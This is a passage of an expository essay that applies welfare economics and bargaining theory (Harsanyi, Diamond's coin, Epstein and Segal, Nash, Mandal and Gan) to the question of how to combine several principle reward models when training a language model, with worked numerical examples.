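In one respect the theorem fits language models better than it fits societies. Mongin and Pivato explain that it holds when everyone uses the same probabilities, but that its assumptions contradict each other when people differ in both tastes and beliefs. A language model's probabilities of sampling each response are known and are the same for every reward model. Different beliefs can still affect the scores, however. For example, a user's question might have two possible meanings. Under one, a response is worth 20 to the first principle and −25 to the second, and under the other these values are swapped. If each reward model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the meaning that suits its own principle, each scores the response at 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2. Both therefore rank it above a response worth 0, although its total value is −5 under either meaning. Mongin and Pivato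 use a similar example of what they call spurious unanimity. Ex ante Pareto is less compelling when reward models' scores agree for incompatible reasons.

### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond answered Harsanyi in a comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). In his example, a government has one indivisible unit of a good. Two people, Ann and Bob, are alike in every relevant way, and each would get a utility of 1 from having the good and 0 from going without. The government can give the good to Ann, or toss a fair coin and give it to the winner.

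| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Toss a coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the two options are equally good. Diamond thought the government should toss the coin, because only the toss gives Bob a fair chance.

Diamond's objection is to independence. Ann and Bob are alike, so society is indifferent between (1, 0), where Ann gets the good, and (0, 1), where Bob does. Giving Ann the good for certain is the same as giving it to her whether a coin lands heads or tails. Under independence, replacing the tails result with the equally good (0, 1) cannot change the value of the whole, so flipping a coin between Ann and Bob is exactly as good as giving Ann the good for certain. Diamond accepted that Ann and Bob each rank lotteries by expected utility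 and that society should respect what they both want, but denied that society's own ranking has to obey the same axioms.

Mongin and Pivato point out that giving up independence is not enough to make the coin toss better than giving the gift to Ann, because dominance also implies that the two are equally good. If the coin lands heads, both options lead to the same result, and if it lands tails, they lead to equally good results. Under dominance, options whose results are equally good however the coin lands are equally good overall. Anyone who prefers the toss therefore also has to reject dominance for society, which is a bigger concession because many theories that drop independence keep dominance.

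Diamond's argument also requires more comparison between people than the sum does. Amartya Sen observed that it depends on comparing levels of utility, so that we can say the person without the good is worse off than the person with it, whereas adding utilities only requires comparing gains. Similarly, applying the coin argument to the novelist's question assumes that a 0 for kindness is as bad as a 0 for honesty, while a weighted sum needs only an exchange rate between points of kindness and points of honesty.

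Many people share the preference for tossing a coin. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because only drawing lots treats people with equal rights equally and guards against partiality. Only the first reason, that drawing lots is fair in itself, conflicts with the theorem. A utilitarian can already count the effects of partiality, because it changes who gets the good and how often. Diamond's objection therefore depends on Ann and Bob having claims to the good. It is a further question whether honesty and kindness have claims in the same sense.

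### Harsanyi's reply

In the title of a 1975 reply, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists had a special exemption from Bayesian rationality. He argued, in part, that a society's choices should meet the same standards of rationality as a person's. Sen objected that this assumes what is in dispute, because Diamond's example tests whether those standards suit society. Harsanyi still called the postulates "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), but this does not explain why someone who is drawn to the coin toss is mistaken.

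Harsanyi's other argument is that chance has already determined people's talents, health and circumstances before they are born. He asked why, if chance makes an allocation fair, an official's lottery would be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". On this view, who would be Ann in Diamond's example was already decided by chance, so giving her the good would be no less fair than tossing a coin.

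Epstein and Segal test the reply on several cases, including Harsanyi's own example, in which society could randomly redistribute genes among people who already have them. Most of us would see no gain in doing so, and Harsanyi took this as evidence against lotteries. Epstein and Segal agree that there is no gain, but because nature has already held a fair lottery, and its winners now have stronger claims to their genes than others do. The case is a problem for the sum because, as Sen noted, a utilitarian would be indifferent between redistributing the genes and leaving them alone. The problem is clearer with organ transplants. Suppose surgeons could swap organs between people without risk or cost. When one person's organ fails, society could leave the loss where it fell or force a randomly chosen person to swap. The sum ranks these policies equally, but Epstein and Segal's society prefers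 to leave the loss where it fell, because its weights depend on the chances people have already had. This also answers the objection that a society that values coin tosses would want to toss again after every result.

A puzzle about school places raises a difficulty for Harsanyi. The Big Questions' *What's Fair is Fair* (2015) argues that if it is fair for children to toss a coin for places at good schools, it seems fair for their parents to toss for them, to do so before the children are born, and then to use any other past event with a random outcome instead. A child's race is the result of such an event, yet hardly anyone thinks it fair to allocate places by race. The natural-lottery argument relies on the step from coin tosses to any past random event, so anyone who accepts it has to explain what is wrong with allocating by race.

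Judge Baldwin's second reason suggests which step of the argument fails. When parents agree to toss a coin, nobody knows who will win, so nobody can choose the rule to favour a particular child, whereas a person who proposes to allocate by race already knows who will benefit. A natural draw is a fair substitute for a coin only if people commit to the rule before they know the result. Harsanyi is right that a coin has no advantage over another equally unpredictable device, but this does not show that it is just as good to use no device and give the good to Ann, whose identity the government knows.

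### Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule

Diamond's objection does not provide a replacement for the independence axiom. Epstein and Segal address this with a theorem that keeps Harsanyi's framework, including expected utility for individuals, but drops expected utility for society. Each of their axioms has a simple interpretation in the coin example.

Under strong Pareto, improving Bob's chance without lowering Ann's makes the policy better, which is possible if the government might otherwise waste the good. Under continuity, a coin that lands heads slightly more than half the time is nearly as good as a fair one.

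Epstein and Segal replace independence with mixture symmetry. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between mixing them in some proportion and mixing them in the reverse proportion. For example, giving Ann a one-third chance of the good and Bob a two-thirds chance is as good as the reverse. They argue that a preference either way would be a bias, since society has already judged the two lotteries equally good. Independence implies mixture symmetry, but it also makes both mixtures as good as giving the good to Ann outright.

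The randomisation preference axiom formalises Diamond's intuition. Under this axiom, if society is indifferent between two lotteries, and one person prefers the first while another prefers the second, then an even chance of each is strictly better than either. The axiom requires disagreement because otherwise there are no competing claims to settle. Ann and Bob each want the good for themselves, so tossing a fair coin for it is strictly better than giving it to either of them outright. Together with the other axioms, randomisation preference implies that a fair coin is better than any biased one.

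Epstein and Segal prove that these axioms hold exactly when society ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. The function must rise in every person's expected utility, and its value halfway between two equally good points must be higher than at either of them. For positive utilities, one family that treats people symmetrically is

W = λ(U_1² + ... + U_n²) + (the sum of U_i U_j over all ordered pairs of different people),

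with λ at least 0 and less than 1. For two people this is λ(U_1² + U_2²) + 2U_1U_2. With λ = 0.5, the possible coins have these values:

| Ann's chance of the good | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic rule | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The values are symmetric around the fair coin, which illustrates mixture symmetry, and they peak there, which illustrates randomisation preference. As λ approaches 1, W approaches the square of the total, which ranks policies as the sum does, and the peak flattens out. Up to a positive constant, W also equals the square of the mean expected utility minus a multiple of the variance in expected utility between people. A smaller λ gives a larger penalty for unequal expected utilities.

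When λ = 0 and there are two reward models, W is 2J_1J_2, which ranks policies exactly as the ex ante product does. This gives developers an axiomatic argument for training on the product of two expected rewards. The argument does not extend to three reward models, because the product then violates mixture symmetry. For example, policies with expected rewards of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (1, 0.125, 0.125) have the same product, 1/64. A mixture that uses the first policy with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4 has a product of about 0.0209, but swapping the probabilities gives about 0.0198.

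The ex ante minimum does worse. Expected rewards of (0.4, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.4) have the same minimum. A mixture with probability 0.25 on the first has a minimum of 0.525, but one with probability 0.75 on the first has a minimum of 0.5. With three reward models, the minimum also violates randomisation preference. It gives 0.4 to (0.4, 0.9, 0.5), to (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) and to an even mixture of them, although the second and third reward models rank the first two in opposite orders.

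These failures count against the minimum only if mixture symmetry is convincing. Epstein and Segal reject a version for three lotteries, because it would make randomising worthless again, and they do not apply it to physical blends. Someone indifferent between a bottle of red wine and a steak may still care whether dinner is two thirds of a bottle with a third of a steak or the reverse. With a coin toss, the person gets one complete prize, because heads and tails exclude each other. Sampling from a policy is like the coin toss, but a response that mixes candour with tact is like the dinner, because its value depends on how well the two go together.

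However, mixture symmetry has less intuitive support than the preference for the coin. Epstein and Segal note that any strictly quasi-concave function of expected utilities, meaning one that is higher between two equally good points than at either of them, gives weight to fair chances. Diamond's objection alone therefore supports that whole class. Choosing a quadratic depends on mixture symmetry, which a developer may find reasonable for Ann and Bob without wanting it for every pair of policies.

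### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a way to accept Diamond's judgement and keep the theorem. He argued that Bob suffers a harm if the government passes him over without a fair chance, and that a complete description of the outcome has to include this harm. "Bob goes without after a fair toss" and "Bob goes without because the government picked Ann" are then different outcomes. If the unfairness lowers Bob's utility by 0.2, giving the good to Ann without a toss leads to utilities of (1, −0.2), which sum to 0.8, while the toss still has a sum of 1. The sum favours the toss without violating independence, because (1, 0) after a toss and (1, −0.2) without one are not equally good.

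For reward models, this means that a score has to depend on more than the response. A principle reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input, so its score cannot reflect whether the policy would have given a kinder response half the time. To reflect that, the score would have to take the form r_i(y, π), with the policy as an extra input. Because the policy changes during training, the reward for a fixed response would change too.

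Once scores can depend on the policy, the weighted sum excludes very little. With two reward models, subtract half the gap between their averages from every score:

r_i(y, π) = r_i(y) − |J_1(π) − J_2(π)|/2.

The average of the two expected scores is now (J_1 + J_2)/2 − |J_1 − J_2|/2, which is the ex ante minimum. This rewrites the minimum as an equally weighted sum, but the developer still faces the same choice between policies.

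Broome's proposal is empty unless the added harm is real and we can say who suffers it. This is plausible for Bob, since people resent being passed over. For a kindness score, the penalty represents harm to the principle of kindness, or possibly to users as a group, and someone has to argue that this harm exists before adding it to the reward.

The theorem also becomes harder to apply, because it assumes a ranking of every lottery over outcomes. That includes a lottery that gives "Bob goes without after a fair toss" with certainty, which cannot exist because a fair toss gives Bob a chance of winning. Mongin and Pivato describe a similar problem with another attempt to rescue Savage-style theorems by redefining outcomes, which fails because the set of options is not rich enough.

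### What a defender of the sum can say

The weighted sum avoids two results that look strange in a language model. Maximizing it never selects a policy that every principle reward model scores lower on average than some other available policy, as maximizing the ex post minimum does with response C. The value of giving one user response A also never depends on how often other users would have received response B, as it does under the ex ante minimum. A developer who chooses a nonlinear rule has to accept one of these results and explain why.

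Defenders of the weighted sum can also answer people who want to give extra weight to low scores. Harsanyi's theorem concerns sums of utilities measured by how people rank gambles, and Sen doubted that these utilities measure how well off people are. If they do not, adding them is not utilitarianism. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a higher total utility than one person with 10 and another with none, though the total well-being is the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point and conclude from it that the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk, so anyone who would refuse to gamble double or quits with their own well-being should also give priority to people who have less.

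For reward models, a developer can use this link directly. Suppose that a response scoring 0.4 for honesty is worth more to the developer than an even chance of a response scoring 1 and a response scoring 0. Then the honesty reward model uses the wrong scale, and 0.4 ought to be more than halfway up. If the developer takes square roots of the scores before adding them, response C gets 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26, while A, B and any mix of them get 1. The sum now selects the compromise, without a minimum, and satisfies Harsanyi's premises for the rescaled reward models. (On the original scale, it breaks ex ante Pareto, as Mongin and Pivato's square roots did.)

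In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves supports setting the scale this way by arguing that "well-being" never had one exact numerical meaning that Harsanyi could have gotten wrong. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow an analogy from Greaves in which warehouse workers can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" might refer to the boxes' edges, faces or volume. Ranking gambles is one reasonable way to choose among such meanings. The argument seems at least as strong for honesty scores, since few people have a prior view about what makes one response twice as honest as another.

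If no other policy has a higher expected reward on every principle, some weighted sum also ranks the policy at the top, though it may tie with others until the KL penalty separates them. This is because the expected rewards of all possible policies fill a polygon like the one in Harsanyi's proof, and at any point on its outer boundary a straight line can touch the polygon without crossing it. The slope of the line gives weights for which that point is among the best. Some weights therefore rank the even mix of A and B at the top. Response C, at (0.4, 0.4), lies inside the boundary, so no nonnegative weights on the original scores can select it.

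The theorem does not tell the developer which weights to use. Harsanyi held that the weights come from whoever makes the moral judgement. When the theorem is applied to people, one can add the principle that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this leads to equal weights on a common scale. The corresponding principle for reward models, that swapping a response's honesty and conciseness scores makes no difference, is much less plausible, so a developer has to choose the weights on other grounds.

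A known weakness of the sum is that it ignores how the scores are spread. Sen made the same objection to utilitarianism. With twelve equally weighted principles, a policy that averages 0.9 on eleven of them and 0.1 on the last has a total of 10, the same as one that averages about 0.83 on all twelve. Raising the weight on the neglected principle helps only if the developer knows in advance which one the policy will neglect. Summing the square roots or logarithms of the scores would penalise a low score on any principle, but these functions apply to each reward model separately, so the matched and crossed policies would still get the same value.

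## The case for averaging first: maximin and bargaining over policies

A developer who objects that the weighted sum ignores how scores are spread can turn to maximin or to Nash's bargaining solution. Both are rules for choosing one option on behalf of several parties, so the result depends on what counts as an option. Training chooses a policy, and a policy's value under each principle reward model is its expected reward. Maximin over policies therefore means maximising min(J_1(π), ..., J_n(π)), which is the ex ante minimum. The ex post minimum applies maximin to single responses, so its best policy always answers a given prompt with the response whose lowest score is highest.

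The bargaining solution also matches the ex ante order, because the mathematician John Nash built lotteries into the theory from the start.

### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and asked how much each should expect to gain. Each person evaluates what Nash called anticipations, which can be certain, such as a new Buick tomorrow, or uncertain, such as a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. The utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two prizes, as in Harsanyi's first premise.

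Nash gave the anticipation of no cooperation a utility of zero for both people and plotted every available anticipation as a point (u_1, u_2). These points must form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. Nash reasoned that if the two people could agree on either of two points, they could also agree to a lottery between them, and varying the odds reaches every point on the segment. A fair bargain might even let chance decide which one of them gains.

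Nash placed three conditions on the point the two people would agree to. No other available point gives both of them more. If other options are removed but the agreed point remains, they still agree on it. If swapping the two people leaves the set of available points unchanged, both gain equally. Only one rule meets these conditions however each person's utility is scaled, and it selects the point with the largest product u_1 u_2.

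We can prove this by rescaling the two utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No point in the set can then have u_1 + u_2 above 2, because the line from such a point to (1, 1) would lie in the set and pass through points whose product exceeds 1. The set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line u_1 + u_2 = 2. If the whole square were available, they would agree on (1, 1), the only point in it that gives them equal utility and leaves no room for both to gain. The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so they would agree on it there too.

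Without lotteries, the argument fails at its second step. In the novelist example, C has the largest product of any single response, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Rescaling C to (1, 1) turns A into (2.5, 0), whose coordinates sum to more than 2.

Suppose two negotiators must agree on a policy for the novelist's question. One cares only about the honesty score and the other only about the kindness score, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. By mixing A and B they can reach any point (x, 1 − x). The product of their scores, x(1 − x), is largest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Always giving C yields a product of 0.16, and adding C to the mixture lowers the product. The Nash solution, which maximizes this product, is therefore the even mix of A and B, worth (0.5, 0.5).

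The ex post product is 0 for A and B and 0.16 for C, so it selects the policy that always gives C. Both negotiators expect 0.4 from that policy and 0.5 from the even mix, so that policy fails the first of Nash's conditions. The ex post product has the same formula as Nash's, but here it selects a policy that rational negotiators would reject in favor of the even mix.

Nash also treated two anticipations as equivalent if they have the same utility for each person, so a point on the graph captures everything that matters about an anticipation. An ex post objective, however, can distinguish between policies with the same expected rewards. The matched and crossed policies both have expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), but their ex post products are 0.41 and 0.09.

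The two orders often select the same policy, however. If a policy that always gives one response reaches the Nash solution, then no other response has a larger product of rewards, so the ex post product selects that response too. This happens in Nash's own example, where Bill and Jack can barter nine objects. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12, Jack gains 5, and no lottery over other trades has a larger product than 60. The same would be true of the novelist's question if C scored (0.6, 0.6). The orders select different policies only if some mixture has a larger product of expected rewards than every single response.

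Researchers who train agents to negotiate use the ex ante form. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues (2023) define the achievable payoffs as the expected utilities of all joint policies and maximise the product of the players' gains. They take the logarithm of that product after averaging, which makes the objective concave without changing the solution.

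### The disagreement point and the scale of the scores

Nash's product multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement, so someone has to specify that fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the disagreement point in reinforcement learning as each agent's fallback return, which a designer must specify but usually leaves implicit. A developer who multiplies raw scores implicitly sets every fallback to zero.

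The reference policy is another natural fallback, since it is what users get if training changes nothing. Suppose it gives A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. Its expected rewards are 0.68 for honesty and 0.28 for kindness. The Nash solution then maximises (J_1 − 0.68)(J_2 − 0.28), which gives a mix of 70% A and 30% B with expected rewards (0.70, 0.30). Both rewards are 0.02 higher than under the reference policy. Maximin applied to gains, which Garrido-Merchán calls the egalitarian solution, selects the same policy.

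With this fallback, the ex post product fails. A scores above the fallback on honesty and below it on kindness, so its product of gains is 0.32 × (−0.28), or about −0.09. B and C also have negative products, because each falls short on honesty. No single response beats the reference policy on both principles, although a mixture does. Worse, a response that scored 0 on both principles would have the highest product, (−0.68) × (−0.28) = 0.19, because two losses multiply to a positive number. A developer could replace negative gains with zero, but then every response to this prompt would have a product of zero and training would receive no signal.

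The bargaining solution also depends on whether the scores are utilities in Nash's sense. Suppose each negotiator's utility is the square root of the score, the same correction that made C the best choice under the weighted sum. C is then worth about 0.63 to each, with a product of 0.4, while the even mix of A and B is still worth 0.5 to each, with a product of 0.25. The negotiators agree on C, so someone who finds C the more sensible answer for the novelist can reach it by correcting the scores and still averaging first.

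Curving only one party's utility scale can leave that party with less. Garrido-Merchán divides a pie between a person whose utility is their share, x, and a risk-averse person whose utility is the square root of theirs, √(1 − x). The Nash solution gives the risk-averse person one third, whereas two people with straight-line utilities would split the pie evenly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, leaves the risk-averse person with about 38%. Suppose the pie is the space in a response, which the model can divide between criticism and encouragement. If a developer curves the kindness scale to protect kindness from very low scores, and then maximises the Nash product, the model spends less of each response on encouragement.

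### The Nash product as a ranking of policies

Nash's solution picks one point, but a training objective must also rank policies that are not optimal. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned the bargaining solution into such a ranking for a whole society. They replaced the disagreement point with an "origin", which they assumed to be one of the worst states for everyone. Individuals rank lotteries over social states, as Nash's bargainers do, and the function ranks those lotteries by the product of everyone's expected gains over the origin.

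Williams cites their paper to support a geometric mean of reward scores, which he describes as the only rule that is Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and independent of irrelevant alternatives. But he applies the rule to each response's scores and then averages, so the result for lotteries does not carry over. Pareto optimality fails in the novelist example, where the ex post geometric mean selects C although another policy has a higher expected reward on both principles.

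Another problem with the citation is that theorems of this kind determine only a ranking. Applying them to single responses therefore does not settle whether to average the product, its square root or its logarithm, and that choice changed the winning policy in the quotation example.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the theorem to policies directly. They consider several stakeholders with different reward functions and an agent that acts in a series of steps. Each stakeholder's value is the expected total reward, which reduces to J_i(π) if the agent gives one response to one prompt. They look for a measure W that scores policies and satisfies four axioms:

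- Pareto optimality: if one policy gives every stakeholder at least as much expected reward as another and gives someone more, it has a higher W.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each stakeholder's values under them.
- Anonymity: W does not change if the stakeholders swap reward functions.
- Continuity: if a policy lies between two others in the ranking, some mixture of those two has the same W as it.

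They prove that if every state has at least four available actions, only the product of the expected rewards, or an increasing transformation of it, satisfies all four axioms. A language model has far more than four possible responses to a prompt, so the theorem applies.

The ex ante minimum fails two of the axioms. It fails Pareto optimality because policies worth (0.4, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.5) have the same minimum. It also fails the axiom about ratios. Of two policies worth (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3), the first has the higher minimum, 0.4 against 0.3. Halving all the honesty scores changes no ratios, but the policies are then worth (0.2, 0.6) and (0.25, 0.3), and the second has the higher minimum. The first policy has the higher product both times. A sum also fails this axiom, since dividing the kindness scores by ten instead changes the totals from 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.46 and 0.53, which reverses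 the ranking.

The two failures are not equally serious. Mandal and Gan also consider generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the expected rewards and gives more weight to the lower ones. With weights of 0.9 on the lower reward and 0.1 on the higher, it behaves almost like the minimum and satisfies Pareto optimality. It still fails the axiom about ratios, as does every other rule that compares the levels of different parties' rewards. Whether that matters depends on how the scores are calibrated. If the scales of the reward models are arbitrary, as they often are after training on pairs of responses, a ranking that changes when someone halves the honesty scores is worthless. If the developer has calibrated the scores so that 0.2 is equally bad for honesty and for kindness, the axiom excludes information that maximin relies on, and a defender of maximin can reasonably reject it.

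Anonymity is also doubtful for principles, because few developers think conciseness matters as much as honesty. A developer who drops anonymity can raise each expected reward to a different power before multiplying, as the asymmetric version of Nash's solution does.

Maximin and the Nash product can lead to quite different policies. Suppose there are only two responses, which score (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 1) on honesty and kindness. The maximin policy always gives the first, since any use of the second lowers the expected honesty score. The Nash product policy gives the second about 44% of the time, which lowers the expected honesty score from 0.1 to about 0.056 and raises the expected kindness score from 0.1 to 0.5.

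Mandal and Gan prove a limit on such losses. Under the Nash policy, every stakeholder gets at least 1/n of what it would get under the maximin policy, where n is the number of stakeholders, and no better guarantee is possible. The reason is that a small step from the Nash policy π* towards any other policy π cannot raise the logarithm of the product, which implies

J_1(π)/J_1(π*) + ... + J_n(π)/J_n(π*) ≤ n.

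No single ratio can then exceed n. Since π can be any policy, each principle gets at least 1/n of the highest expected reward that any policy could give it. This is half with two principles, but only one twelfth with twelve. The ex post product has no such guarantee. In the novelist example it gives each principle 0.4 of its best possible score, and if C scored (0.1, 0.1), the product would still select C and give each principle 0.1.

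### Agreeing before or after the uncertainty resolves

Bargainers can also be uncertain about which problem they will face. Myerson asked whether it matters if they agree on a plan before they find out. His theorems concern rules that choose one point from each convex set of utilities. A linear rule's choice for an average of two sets is the average of its choices for each. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, describes a related condition, in which an arbitrator plans what to do in each possible problem and the plan's expected outcome must be the solution to the expected problem.

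For example, suppose one of two prompts will arrive, with equal probability. The possible responses to the first prompt score (1, 0) or (0, 0.5), and the possible responses to the second prompt score (0.5, 0) or (0, 1). The table shows the expected rewards if the negotiators apply each rule after seeing the prompt, and if they apply it in advance to their average rewards over both prompts.

| Rule | On the first prompt | On the second prompt | Average if they wait | Average if they settle in advance |
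|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Minimum | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Product | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.375, 0.375) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Only the sum gives the same result whether rewards are combined before or after averaging. Myerson's first theorem generalises this by proving that a linear rule must be utilitarian if it never leaves room for everyone to gain. The economist Franz Prettenthaler interprets linearity as the requirement that ex ante and ex post evaluation agree, which only utilitarian rules meet. The order of combining and averaging therefore matters to a developer who uses maximin or the Nash product.

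Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity. Under a concave rule, settling in advance gives every party at least as much, on average, as waiting. If the rule is also Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Maximin is egalitarian, so every party in a group that will apply it has a reason to apply it early. The theorem assumes that a party can always accept less than it might have had, which makes an equal split possible.

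The Nash solution is Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it cannot be concave. In the table both negotiators gain by settling in advance, but in other cases one of them can lose. Suppose the responses to the first prompt score (1, 0) or (0, 1), and those to the second score (0.25, 0), (0.2, 0.9) or (0, 1). If the negotiators wait, the Nash solutions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9), which average (0.35, 0.7). If they settle in advance, the Nash solution is (0.525, 0.525), so the kindness negotiator gets 0.525 instead of 0.7. Under maximin both would gain by settling in advance, from about 0.37 to 0.525 each.

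The argument for averaging first across prompts is stronger for maximin than for the Nash product, because only maximin guarantees that no party would benefit from waiting to bargain until the prompt is known. With a single prompt, there is nothing to wait for, and the case for averaging first rests on Nash's original argument that the parties can agree to a lottery.

Some economists conclude from results like these that bargainers should use a sum after all. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, replaced Nash's independence condition with a weak form of linearity and arrived at relative utilitarianism. This rule rescales each party's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and the party's best outcome is worth 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. Unlike the Nash solution, it is efficient when the bargainers face a lottery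 over future problems. The table shows the Nash solution's inefficiency, since negotiators who apply the Nash product to each prompt get 0.375 each when 0.5 each was available.

### The objection from dominance

Averaging first can rank a mixture above an option that beats every response in the mixture. Under the minimum, A and B each score 0 and C scores 0.4, but the ex ante minimum of an even mix of A and B is 0.5. The mix therefore ranks above C, although both of its possible responses are worse than C by the developer's own measure.

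Fleurbaey uses climate change to illustrate the problem. Suppose that in one possible scenario people at extreme latitudes gain and people at low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Both scenarios end in a much worse distribution of well-being than if the climate had stayed the same. But if everyone is as likely to gain as to lose, expected well-being may not fall for anyone, and the change is harmless under a rule based only on expected well-being. Fleurbaey finds it strange to call a change harmless while being certain that it will end in catastrophe.

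Fleurbaey supports dominance with a thought experiment about an adviser who ranks final outcomes exactly as you do and also knows which scenario will occur. You should follow this adviser's recommendation. If one option is better in every scenario, you already know the adviser would recommend it, so you should choose it now. An adviser who ranked outcomes by the developer's minimum and knew whether the software would draw A or B would recommend C in either case.

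The two negotiators would not both take this advice. Before the draw, both prefer the mix to C. If they knew the draw would be A, the honesty negotiator would still want to keep the mix, because A scores 1 on honesty and C scores 0.4. If they knew it would be B, the kindness negotiator would want to keep it. The advice makes sense only to someone who ranks individual responses by their minimum score, and neither negotiator does.

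The strength of the objection therefore depends on why the developer chose maximin. If the minimum measures how good a response is, perhaps because a response is only as acceptable as its worst feature, dominance is hard to reject and the ex ante minimum contradicts the developer's own view. If the minimum is a way of treating several parties fairly, a single response has no overall value to compare with C, and the climate example loses much of its force. It keeps some because most people think a world in which half the population has been ruined is bad, even if everybody had the same chance of being ruined.

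The dominance argument assumes that the numbers contain all the relevant information, including how the outcome came about, so Fleurbaey allows for a further reply. If fairness counts as part of the outcome, as Broome proposes, A and B could be worth more when they come from the even mix, and C need not beat them. This proposal has the same difficulty here as it did with the weighted sum.

Peitler raises a related objection to the Nash solution. Like Harsanyi, he holds that choices made for a group should satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The Nash solution violates them, because an arbitrator who follows it when awarding one indivisible item must strictly prefer tossing a coin to giving the item to either person outright.

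He gives three explanations for the appeal of the coin toss, all of which he considers compatible with expected utility. People may feel better about losing a public toss than about being passed over, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite. To set aside the first explanation, he suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Sampling from a language model is much like a secret toss, because the person who asked about the novel sees only one response. Public fairness therefore cannot justify the even mix in this case.

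Peitler's objection still does not favour the ex post product. He proposes replacing Nash's rule with relative utilitarianism. In the novelist example, where the best possible score is 1 on both principles, relative utilitarianism values A, B and every mix of the two at 1 and C at 0.8. An arbitrator who follows Peitler would be indifferent between A and B, and would reject C for the same reason as the negotiators. In bargaining theory, critics and defenders of lotteries both require that no available agreement gives everyone more than the chosen one.

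### Why not draw again?

A preference for lotteries seems to lead to endless lotteries. Suppose the software draws B, which scores (0, 1). The ex ante minimum of giving B for certain is 0 and that of a new draw is 0.5, so a developer who reapplies the rule should discard B and draw again. The same reasoning applies to the next draw, and the user never gets a response. Fleurbaey lists several economists who have raised this objection, including Myerson.

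Epstein and Segal answer that the objection depends on forgetting the first draw. Once Ann has won a fair toss for an indivisible good, she and Bob no longer have equal claims to it, so there is no case for tossing again. To make this precise, they evaluate each option after the draw as part of the whole lottery, including the branch that did not happen. If the unrealised branch q had probability α, the value of an option p after the draw is

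V*(p) = V(αq + (1 − α)p),

where V is the value that the society assigned to lotteries at the start. In the novelist example, suppose the software has drawn A. The unrealised branch is B, which had probability 1/2. Keeping A makes the whole lottery worth (0.5, 0.5), with a product of 0.25 and a minimum of 0.5. Drawing again makes it worth (0.25, 0.75), with a product of about 0.19 and a minimum of 0.25. Under both rules the developer keeps A.

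Their formula also applies when decisions remain after the draw. Epstein and Segal describe two people who will share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. If society maximises the product of expected utilities, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. If the first person wins, the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would produce 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a society that applied the product again would break its promise to split the money. If society instead takes into account the loser's earlier chance of winning, it maximises u_1 u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2. The plan is then worth 172 and the alternative 156, so society keeps its promise.

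A language model faces a similar situation halfway through a response. Once it has sampled a blunt opening, a rule based only on the remaining text would make the ending unusually kind to compensate. Under Epstein and Segal's formula, the ending can stay blunt because the gentle opening that the model might have sampled already balances the blunt one.

Their answer works for a developer, who can commit to a policy before any draw. But a mixture is a fair compromise only if people accept the result of the draw, and a user can ask the same question again. If the novelist asks once more whenever the first response is A, and accepts whatever comes next, the final response is B three quarters of the time. The expected rewards are then (0.25, 0.75), so the ex ante minimum is 0.25, lower than the 0.4 the model would get by always giving C.

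The axioms of Epstein and Segal also leave open when to start counting past chances. Epstein and Segal note that each person's weight at any later time follows from the starting weights and every lottery since. The starting time is obvious for a coin toss between Ann and Bob, but a language model draws responses for millions of people. A developer who follows their approach has to decide whether a draw that gave one user a blunt response counts as a past chance for the kindness principle when the next user asks.

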